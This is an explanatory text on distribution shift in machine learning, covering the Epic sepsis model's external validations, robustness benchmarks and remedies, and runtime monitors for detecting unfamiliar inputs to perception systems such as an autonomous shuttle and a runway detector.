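If the hospital buys a second shuttle for a coastal town where 30% of trips are foggy, the error rate there is

0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% = 7.4%

The same model makes errors more than two and a half times as often. This calculation assumes that its accuracy in each kind of weather stays the same and only the mix of weather changes. If the coastal fog is thicker than the fog in the test, the true error rate will be higher than 7.4%. Buyers can do this calculation with local weather records if the maker publishes the accuracy for each kind of weather, but not if it publishes only a single average.

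The second calculation concerns a medical test. Its *sensitivity*, the share of ill people it detects, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, is 95%. A doctor with a positive result wants to know a third quantity, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of positive results that are right. If π is the proportion of people who have the disease,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

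When a medical test moves from a specialist ward to general screening, its positive results can become much less reliable because fewer of the people tested are ill. Suppose the test detects 90% of people who are ill and gives false alarms for 5% of those who are not. Among 10,000 people with a prevalence of 10%, it gives 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so its positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) is 67%. With a prevalence of 1%, it gives 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, and the value falls to 15%.

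This example assumes pure label shift, meaning that prevalence changes while sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. That assumption is often wrong. Patients in a screening programme tend to have milder disease, which is harder to detect, and patients on a specialist ward have other illnesses that can cause false positives.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case of these problems involves a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The program gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100.

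In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction program, meaning a test on patients from outside the places that supplied the development data. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 7% involved sepsis. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without; random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the program flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Patients it flagged had a 12% chance of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

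The move to a new hospital may not explain the whole drop, because the team had also changed the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

The program's measured accuracy depended heavily on which predictions were counted. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 when every score up to discharge was included, but 0.62 when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were included. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when scores from after clinicians had begun to order tests or treatment for sepsis were also excluded. The program used antibiotic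 orders as an input, so some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. Early scores are also based on less data, which would make any model less accurate, but an alert is useful only if it comes before the doctor acts.

Results also differed between hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with heterogeneity of 99.7%. Nearly all the variation between results therefore reflected real differences rather than chance, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to the model's performance at any one hospital.

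*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with those in the third week after it. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure accuracy, and the alerts may have been no less accurate than before, but staff had to deal with many more of them.

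Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of model and lets each hospital retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. However, every site had retrained the new version, so the study did not measure how it performs without local data.

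The sites still differed widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. Specificity also varied, so a hospital can't work out its own false-alarm rate from another hospital's figures and a local count of cases. After exclusions, the sepsis rate was 4.1% at Michigan and 1.8% at MetroHealth, in Cleveland. With Michigan's specificity of 83%, the formula above gives MetroHealth a positive predictive value of about 6%. The actual value was 20%, higher than Michigan's 13%, because specificity at MetroHealth was 96%.

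Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, tested the program on its own patients without showing clinicians the results. For more than five months in 2024, the program scored every patient every 15 minutes. A silent trial like this avoids a problem in studies of live alerts. The definition of sepsis includes clinicians' orders for antibiotics and cultures, so an alert that prompts an order can appear correct because of that order.

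*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 overall from that trial, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up three-quarters of the sepsis cases. Much of the overall figure probably came from separating these patients from the 135,000 whom the emergency department sent home, very few of whom had sepsis. The definition of sepsis also affected the result, with the same scores giving an AUROC of 0.94 under one official definition and 0.85 under another.

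The trial's setup also suggests a fault test. When a patient had no record of oxygen delivery, the software assumed the patient was breathing ordinary air. That is reasonable for most people but wrong for a patient on a ventilator whose record failed to arrive. A tester could delete the oxygen records of ventilated patients and measure how far their scores fall.

### Whether good results carry over

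Researchers have built public benchmarks to study these questions on a larger scale. ImageNet-C (2019) applies 15 artificial corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, to a standard set of photographs, each at five levels of severity. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects natural shifts, including differences between hospitals in tissue slides and between cameras in wildlife photographs.

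These benchmarks produced an encouraging result. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many image models on ordinary and shifted test data. After a transformation Φ⁻¹ that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the results fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ *a* · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + *b*

When *a* is positive, the model that does best on the ordinary test also does best after the shift. This held across different model designs, amounts of training data and training times. The line predicts how models rank, but every model on it may still lose 15 points of accuracy in the new conditions. The relation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for the tissue slides.

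In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues (2022) found that the line sloped the other way on the tissue slides and on four of five other datasets. Where this happens, a team that picks the model with the best ordinary accuracy could be picking one of the worst for the new hospital.

Models' accuracy under ordinary and shifted conditions can be strongly correlated across a whole benchmark but negatively correlated on a large part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Over the whole test set, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search for the images on which the correlation was lowest,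 and it found a group of 55,000, out of 71,433, with a correlation of −0.60.

To guard against a chance finding, Salaudeen and colleagues ran this search with one group of models and confirmed the result on others. Random subsets kept their positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The affected patients are harder to identify. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. But one category of these conditions appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images, so a hospital could not use it to pick out the patients at risk.

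The reversals probably come from *spurious correlations*, shortcuts that work in the training data but can fail elsewhere. If most training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, a model can learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal. It will still score well on photographs from a new country if the cows there also stand on grass. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks change the setting in this way but leave the harmful shortcut working. A better test would include camels on grass. To design one, developers need to guess which shortcuts their model might have learned, and subject experts can help.

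### Larger pretrained models

Most developers now start from a model pretrained on a very large, general dataset. In *nnFoundation* (2026), a study of radiology models, pretrained models did better under distribution shift than models trained from scratch. Two of the pretrained models also show how robustness differs from performance. One had the highest accuracy on the shifted data, but the other's accuracy dropped less when the data shifted.

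Size alone explains little of the benefit. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) tested models that read tissue slides and found only a weak correlation (0.15 to 0.55) between parameter count and robustness. It attributed the differences mainly to design and the variety of the training data. Pretraining does not remove the gap either. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined models for tabular data. A few did marginally better on some shifted data, but the gap persisted across every pretraining strategy and type of shift. It was small for a geographic shift in voting data and largest for a socioeconomic shift in data on childhood lead exposure.

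Part of the apparent progress may come from testing models on conditions they have already seen. A model pretrained on much of the internet has probably seen sketches, clip art and wildlife photographs, which are the "unseen" conditions in standard benchmarks. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warned that pretrained weights can leak information about the test data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found the usual benchmarks too easy for large models and gave exposure during pretraining as a possible reason.

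Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tried to separate the two effects. They used CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and measured how closely it matched each test image to its correct label. They then trained the model further on images from other conditions and tested it. Accuracy was close to perfect on images that CLIP had initially matched well and could be almost zero on those it had matched badly. Recent training methods did no better than older ones on the badly matched images. Calculating this match score requires the correct label, so developers can use it to sort a test set but not to warn a user. The split also depends on the model, since a stronger one would match more of the images well.

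Larger pretrained models therefore narrow the gap mostly by making fewer conditions unfamiliar. To find out how a model handles conditions that are still unfamiliar, a team needs test data that pretraining could not have included, such as recordings made after the model's cut-off date or images from a hospital that has never published any.

### Ways to make a model more robust

Each of the common remedies suits a different kind of shift.

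| Remedy | Shift it suits | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Broader data: collect examples from more sites, seasons and users | Covariate shift that someone can foresee and record | New sites resemble the old ones, or carry the same shortcut |
| Augmentation: train on artificially altered copies | Changes in appearance that leave the right answer alone, such as blur or lighting | The alteration changes the answer, or differs from the real condition |
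| Reweighting: count some training cases more than others | Covariate or label shift with known new proportions | Rare cases get huge weights; missing cases stay missing |
| Adaptation at test time: adjust the model to unlabelled inputs during use | A steady change in the inputs, such as a new scanner | The mix of cases changes and the model adjusts to that instead |

Broader data is the safest choice where a team can afford to collect it, because it adds information, while the other three methods mostly rearrange or imitate existing data. Augmentation costs little, but it requires someone who understands the task. Flipping images left to right may be harmless for street scenes, but it puts the heart on the wrong side in a chest X-ray. Testers should also leave some corruptions out of training, or they will only learn that the model has memorised them.

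Reweighting can be exact under pure label shift. A positive result on the invented medical test multiplies the odds of disease by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. At a prevalence of 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:1, which is the 67% found earlier. At 1%, they rise from 1:99 to 2:11, which is the 15%. A clinic that knows its new prevalence can correct every score this way without retraining the model.

Under covariate shift the price is a smaller effective sample. Suppose a clinic has 950 X-rays of adults and 50 of children, and children will make up half its future patients. Each child's image gets a weight *w* of 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, and each adult's about 0.53. The effective sample size is

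(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² ≈ 190

so 1,000 images give about as much information as 190 would without weights. If five of the 50 children's images have wrong labels, those five now carry 5% of the total weight.

Adaptation at test time is the hardest to check. A simple version recalculates the typical brightness and contrast of incoming images and adjusts the network to match. This works well if a new scanner makes every image darker. But if the clinic sees only emergencies at night, most of its patients may have fluid in their lungs, and the software may treat the resulting white areas as normal. Because the adjustment also changes the model after it has passed its tests, testers have to examine the adjustment itself, by feeding the software long runs of unusual cases and checking whether it recovers when ordinary ones return.

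Researchers have also designed many training methods for unseen conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine of them on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) attributes such results to theory that assumes many varied training conditions, or some knowledge of the new ones, when developers usually have neither. Some simpler techniques help, such as averaging several models or keeping a pretrained model close to its starting point during further training.

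None of these remedies deals with concept shift, such as the hospital's new size limit for urgent lung nodules. Training on more old images will only reinforce the old rule, so the hospital has to label new cases or write the new limit into the software that uses the model's measurements.

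## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the system runs

A deployed model will receive some inputs that no test covered, however carefully a team trains and tests it. A runtime monitor has to flag those inputs before anyone acts on the model's output. Engineers build monitors for three purposes, and a monitor that works well for one can be nearly useless for another.

### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the problem each one detects. An *operating-conditions monitor* checks that the system is inside its stated limits, usually with sensors that the model doesn't use. A *novelty monitor*, which they call an OOD monitor, measures how far an input lies from the training data. An *error monitor*, which they call an out-of-model-scope monitor, checks the model's internal values or outputs for signs that this particular model is about to be wrong.

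The invented hospital shuttle could use all three monitors. An operating-conditions monitor would stop it in snow, and a novelty monitor could flag the sofa in its lane. A pedestrian half hidden by a parked van would trigger neither alarm, but the network may still miss her, and only an error monitor could predict that mistake. The network may recognise the sofa as an obstacle even if it never trained on one, and the novelty alarm would then be unnecessary.

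Most published "OOD detectors" use the network's internal values or outputs, so Dario and colleagues class them as error monitors. When such a detector flags an input, nobody can tell whether the input was unusual or the network misread an ordinary one. Engineers should test a novelty monitor by checking whether the inputs it flags differ from the training data, and an error monitor by checking whether the model was wrong about the inputs it flags.

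### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tried one simple monitor of each kind on their runway-finding program. They started with 12,212 synthetic training images from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches, and kept the 64% that lay inside the stated operating conditions. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five others for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways.

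The detector draws a box around the runway. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area covered by the two boxes. The whole image counted as an error if the detector missed a runway or made a false detection.

The operating-conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against a permitted approach cone, which runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway and allows up to 10 degrees of roll. The monitor used records from the dataset in place of readings from the aircraft's sensors. These records included no weather data, so the monitor could not check the weather.

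The novelty monitor measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the number of edges. It rejected an image if any one of these was extreme compared with the training images. The error monitor used values from the network's last layer. The researchers grouped the values that accompanied correct detections in training and drew a box around each group. At runtime, the monitor rejected anything outside all the boxes.

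Three metrics describe the results, each as a share of all test images. The *safety gain* is the share that the detector got wrong and the monitor rejected. The *residual hazard* is the share that the detector got wrong and the monitor accepted. The *availability cost* is the share that the detector got right but the monitor rejected. The last two columns below are calculated from these metrics.

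| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

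Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. The error rate was 20.2% across all images and only slightly lower, 17.7%, among those the monitors accepted. If a monitor rejected images at random, 20.2% of its rejections would be errors, and the operating-conditions and novelty monitors did barely better. The error monitor did clearly better than chance, and on its own it lowered the error rate among accepted images to 18.1% while rejecting only 11% of images.

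Dario and colleagues describe the monitors as complementary because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. The overlap was small, but three monitors that caught these shares of errors independently would have caught about 51% together, so chance would also produce a small overlap. The operating-conditions monitor is not only for catching errors. Nobody has shown the system to be safe outside the approach cone, so a rejection there can be right even when the detector finds the runway.

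A second experiment added fog, noise, extra brightness and two kinds of blur to the test images, each at three strengths. The operating-conditions monitor could not detect these changes because the aircraft's recorded position had not changed. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The novelty monitor rejected every image and so caught every error, while the error monitor caught only 6% of them. Under the lightest noise, the novelty monitor still rejected 99.8% of images, although the detector was right on 68%. Medium frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, to 39%, but the novelty monitor caught only about 16% of those errors, probably because the blur hardly changed the four properties.

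The three monitors were deliberately simple, and better ones exist. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors of this kind reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

### Four common scores

Brightness and edges cannot distinguish a sofa from a parked car, so most researchers use the network itself to measure how unfamiliar an input is. A classifier with *K* classes ends in *K* numbers called logits, *z*₁ to *z*_K, one for each class. The oldest of the common scores converts these to probabilities and takes the largest, the *maximum softmax probability*:

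s(*x*) = max_k exp(*z*_k) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j)

The *energy* score uses the same logits without dividing by their total:

s(*x*) = log Σ_j exp(*z*_j)

Strictly, this is the negative of the energy, so that a higher score means a more familiar input, as with the other scores here.

Suppose the shuttle's classifier distinguishes cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and gives one image the logits 6, 2 and 1. The image's maximum softmax probability is 0.976 and its energy score is 6.02. Another image gets the logits 1, −3 and −4. Its maximum softmax probability is also 0.976, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, but its energy score is only 1.02 because all three logits are lower.

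However, more information does not always make a monitor better. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared scores for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, the energy score missed 48% of unfamiliar images on average, and the older softmax score missed 37%.

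The other two scores use *features*, the list of numbers *h*(*x*) that the network computes just before the logits. For the *Mahalanobis distance*, engineers first calculate the mean feature vector μ_c of each class in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those means. The score is then the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class:

s(*x*) = −min_c (*h*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − μ_c)

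The matrix makes a given distance count for less in directions where familiar inputs vary widely. For example, if a class has a mean of zero and two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 10, an input at (0, 10) has a squared distance of 10²/10² = 1, which is ordinary. An input at (5, 0) is closer to the mean in straight-line distance, but its squared distance is 5²/1² = 25, which is very unusual.

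The *nearest-neighbour distance* makes no assumption about the shape of a class. Engineers store the features of the training inputs, usually after scaling each vector to length 1. At runtime, the monitor finds the *k*-th closest stored vector and uses the distance to it:

s(*x*) = −‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₍ₖ₎‖

Using the fifth neighbour instead of the first stops a single odd training image from making similar inputs look familiar. Searching for neighbours takes memory and time, which can matter in a vehicle.

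### From a score to an alarm

A monitor flags any input whose score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers score familiar inputs that they kept out of training and choose a value that 95% of the scores exceed. With 2,000 such inputs, this is roughly the hundredth-lowest score. The method needs no unfamiliar examples, but it fixes only the rate of false alarms, and the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor catches depends on which ones the system receives.

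Researchers usually report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, used earlier for the sepsis models, here measures how well the score ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones across all thresholds. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

Papers disagree about which class is positive when they report a false positive rate (FPR). In FPR95 the familiar class is positive, so a false positive is a missed unfamiliar input. Dario and colleagues count a rejection as a positive, so their false positive is a false alarm. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) also uses the term for false alarms. Liang and colleagues define it both ways in the same paper. A "5% false positive rate" can therefore mean that a monitor stops one ordinary trip in 20 or that it misses one hazard in 20. Buyers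 can avoid this ambiguity by asking for the *false-alarm rate* and the *miss rate* by name.

Even a good pair of rates can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare, for the same reason that a medical test loses value in general screening. Suppose, with invented figures, that one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of those while raising false alarms on 5% of the rest. Among a million inputs:

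- 1,000 are unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 950 of them.
- 999,000 are familiar, and the monitor flags 49,950 of them.

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms (1.9%) are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% while the monitor still caught the same share of unfamiliar inputs. Lowering the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the monitor miss more unfamiliar inputs, and FPR95 does not measure how many more.

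If camera images arrive ten times a second, a million of them cover about 28 hours, and the false alarms average one every two seconds. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts. If errors on successive images were independent, the probability of five false alarms in a row would be about three in ten million. But successive images are nearly identical, so whatever caused the first false alarm will often cause the next four. Waiting for five alarms also delays a true alarm by half a second.

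### The case against detectors built on classifiers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better formula cannot fix scores like these, because they do not measure what a user wants to know, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature distances measure whether the network's internal values are unusual, and softmax and energy scores measure how strongly the network favours its existing labels. Training a network only to separate familiar classes does not require it to learn what separates those classes from everything else.

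Their clearest example is a network trained on photographs of cats, airplanes and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on photographs of dogs. Fur and four legs had been enough to distinguish a cat from a truck, so the network had not learned to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance flagged the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

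Li and colleagues built an "oracle" to find out how much of the problem lies in the features. Using four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of a particular unfamiliar set. A real monitor would not have examples of the unfamiliar set in advance. Even the oracle could not separate the two cleanly on the harder sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one cannot.

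The oracle experiment also revealed a second source of error, which is that networks often contain useful features mixed with many irrelevant ones. When the researchers used the unfamiliar set to choose the best combinations of features, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best choice for one kind of novelty made detection of other kinds worse. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in 19 further tests. A classifier given labelled examples of the novelty could find it nearly perfectly in most of them, and no detector without examples could match it.

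Scores based on logits also fail because an image can be ambiguous without being unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network spreads its probability across several labels. Li and colleagues found that these scores separated such images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also assigned high confidence to pictures of stripes, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar sets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

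An alternative is to model the training data directly and flag any input with a low probability. Li and colleagues object that rare is not the same as unfamiliar. If a dataset contains 1,000 breeds of dog and ten of cat, with equal total numbers of dogs and cats, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate any one dog as 100 times less likely than any one cat. That estimate is correct, but it is no use for detecting unfamiliar animals such as birds. Someone has to decide which differences matter before a monitor can measure them.

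The argument is sound for monitors meant to detect novelty itself. But the shuttle must brake for a dog whether its network labels it "dog" or "cat", so a monitor that cannot tell dogs from cats may do no harm in that case.

### Predicting the model's errors

One alternative is to predict errors rather than detect novelty, since errors are what can hurt people. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for YOLOv8, a program that finds people in photographs. They labelled each training image "safe" if YOLOv8 had found everyone in it and "unsafe" otherwise. Their monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. It learns to convert each model's features into a vector of 64 numbers, so that the two vectors point in similar directions for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones.

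On ordinary photographs, this monitor separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.929, while three conventional novelty detectors scored between 0.525 and 0.543. At a 5% false alarm rate, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. Part of the monitor's advantage came from training on examples of failure, which the conventional detectors did not have. But with a simpler monitor trained on the same labels, the figure was only 69.1%. Recall among accepted images also excludes the people in rejected images, whose safety depends on what the system does next.

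The new monitor's advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and bad weather, YOLOv8 found an average of 29.1% of people without a monitor and 34.2% in the images that the new monitor accepted. The nearest-neighbour detector reached 32.8%, and two of the conventional detectors did better than the new monitor on sketches. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for both ordinary and new kinds of image, but its results support that figure only for ordinary images.

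The runway experiment showed the same pattern. Its error monitor was the best of the three on ordinary images but caught almost nothing under heavy noise. An error monitor learns from the model's past failures, and a new condition can make the model fail in a way that looks different. Predicting errors is the better target, but the system still needs to detect novelty.

Some systems use both kinds of score. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a prediction only if its novelty score and confidence score both pass their thresholds. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. For a classifier trained on photographs in 100 classes, adding the best novelty score raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 when the unfamiliar images,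 such as house numbers and textures, were very different from the training images. When the unfamiliar images resembled the training images, F1 rose only from 67.4 to 67.7.

### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Developers can use *outlier exposure* to teach a classifier what unfamiliar inputs look like. They add a set of unrelated images to the training data and train the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes for these images. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Liang and colleagues, this cut the average FPR95 from 37.2% to 14.9%. The rate fell from 25.8% to 1.1% for photographs of house numbers but rose slightly for handwritten digits, from 23.6% to 25.9%.

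Li and colleagues also found no benefit for handwritten digits, probably because digits look so unlike the photographs used as outliers. They found that training a network to make less confident predictions on unusual images lowered its accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects shown in an unfamiliar style or with added noise. Improving the detection of unfamiliar inputs may therefore cause more errors on inputs the model could otherwise have classified correctly.

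Adding a "something else" class has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "something else" class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Outlier examples are worth using when developers can list the unfamiliar objects a system is likely to meet, such as those that fall off lorries, but they offer much less protection against kinds of object nobody listed.

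### Independent sensors and second models

The critique by Li and colleagues applies to monitors that depend on the classifier's training, so a monitor with its own source of information avoids much of it. A road thermometer detects freezing conditions whether or not the camera network has learned to recognise ice. If the shuttle's laser scanner indicates a solid object ahead but the camera network indicates a clear lane, one of them is wrong, and the shuttle can slow down without identifying the object.

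An independent sensor detects only what it measures, though. The runway monitor, for example, could not detect fog or noise. Two sensors can also fail together. Heavy rain scatters laser light and blurs camera images, so a laser sensor and a camera may both miss the same pedestrian and report a clear road. Engineers should list such shared causes and test the sensors together under each one.

A second model is a cheaper way to get a partly independent check. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) describes a monitor that takes the label a detector has given an object, such as "chair", and prompts SAM3, a general-purpose image model, to find a chair in the same place. If SAM3 finds none, the monitor treats the object as unfamiliar. SAM3 failed to find at least one real chair, so the monitor wrongly treated it as unfamiliar. Both models also receive the same pixels, so a dirty lens affects both.

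### Detectors based on vision-language models

Newer detectors use models such as CLIP, which can compare a picture with any phrase. This gives them a much wider range of concepts than a classifier with a fixed list of labels. A common method compares the image with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of *negative labels*, names of things that do not belong to any of them:

s(*x*) = *F* / (*F* + *N*)

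Here *F* is the image's total similarity to the familiar names, and *N* is its total similarity to the negative labels. The method exponentiates each similarity before adding it, so the closest matches contribute most. For the shuttle, the familiar names might include "car" and "cyclist", and the negative labels "sofa" and "horse".

Some results look close to perfect. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.984 for its own CLIP-based method on the ImageNet-54 benchmark, compared with 0.815 for a score that uses only CLIP's largest logit.

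In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a much harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 images in its validation set that human labellers had put in one of the 1,000 classes but that belong to none of them, such as a tropical fish labelled "electric ray". Eight vision-language models with ordinary scores had FPR95 values from 71.8% to 87.0%. Negative labels from a general dictionary helped a little. When a language model listed 20 close relatives of each familiar class, about 19,600 negative labels in all, the best FPR95 fell to about 51%. With the correct names of the objects in the 655 images as negative labels, the best model's FPR95 was 6%.

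This last result answers part of the critique, because the features of a large vision-language model can separate nearly all of these images from the familiar classes, while the features of the cat, airplane and truck network could not do this for dogs. But the detector performs this well only if someone has already named the unfamiliar object, which cannot be assumed in unforeseen conditions. Long lists written by language models reduce this problem because they cover far more than a team of engineers would think of. The test set is also unusually hard because it consists of images that had fooled people, and a shuttle will meet many unfamiliar objects that are easier to recognise.

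### Choosing and validating a monitor

The choice of monitor should depend on the hazard. If a sensor can measure the dangerous condition directly, as with rain or road temperature, a rule based on that measurement is usually best, because engineers can verify it and explain each alarm. If the danger is that the model will fail on ordinary inputs, an error monitor trained on its past failures is likely to catch the most failures. Novelty scores are suited to the remaining hazards and need the most testing.

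The team should then decide how many false alarms the service can tolerate, which depends on how much disruption each one causes. If a false alarm stops the shuttle and passengers will accept one stop an hour, a monitor that checks ten camera images a second can raise only one false alarm per 36,000 images, a rate of about 0.003%. The team should compare monitors by the share of unfamiliar inputs they detect at that rate, because this can differ greatly between two monitors with the same AUROC.

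A monitor's performance on the inputs used to tune it cannot show how well it handles other kinds of unfamiliar input. Li, Sha and colleagues set their two thresholds using one collection of photographs as the unfamiliar images, then tested on handwritten digits. F1 was 26.0, compared with 31.9 for the best thresholds chosen with hindsight. Performance can vary far more than this between test sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested one classifier on many unfamiliar sets. Even with the best of 21 scores chosen for each set, FPR95 ranged from 1.2% for plants to 65.0% for their own images.

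Monitors therefore need separate held-out conditions, just as models do. The shuttle's makers might tune the monitor on animals and fallen branches, choose between versions on smoke and low sun, and keep floodwater and people in costume for a single final test. They should include unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones and report the results for each kind separately. They also need unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly, to measure how often the monitor interrupts it unnecessarily.

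A miss rate measured on a small sample can be misleading. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that the standard error of a miss rate measured on *n* independent images is at most 1/(2√*n*). An estimate from 655 images is very likely within four percentage points of the true value, but one from 50 images could be off by 14 points.

A test set may also contain familiar inputs mislabelled as unfamiliar. Balachandran found a detector with an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, on a benchmark of scanned documents. The "unfamiliar" class was memos, but the model had trained on memos, and the detector's examples of familiar documents included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911. One can quickly check for this fault by training a simple classifier on labelled examples of the two groups. If it separates them almost perfectly while the best ordinary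 detector has an AUROC below 0.65, the unfamiliar class has probably leaked into the familiar data. The check caught 18 of 20 leaks that Balachandran planted and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean tests.

Before the monitor controls anything, the makers should run it silently at each site and count its alarms, because the right threshold can differ between towns, as it did between hospitals for the sepsis model. They should then let it control the shuttle on a test track and check how the vehicle responds to each alarm, because the car that led to Waymo's flood recall detected the water but drove on.

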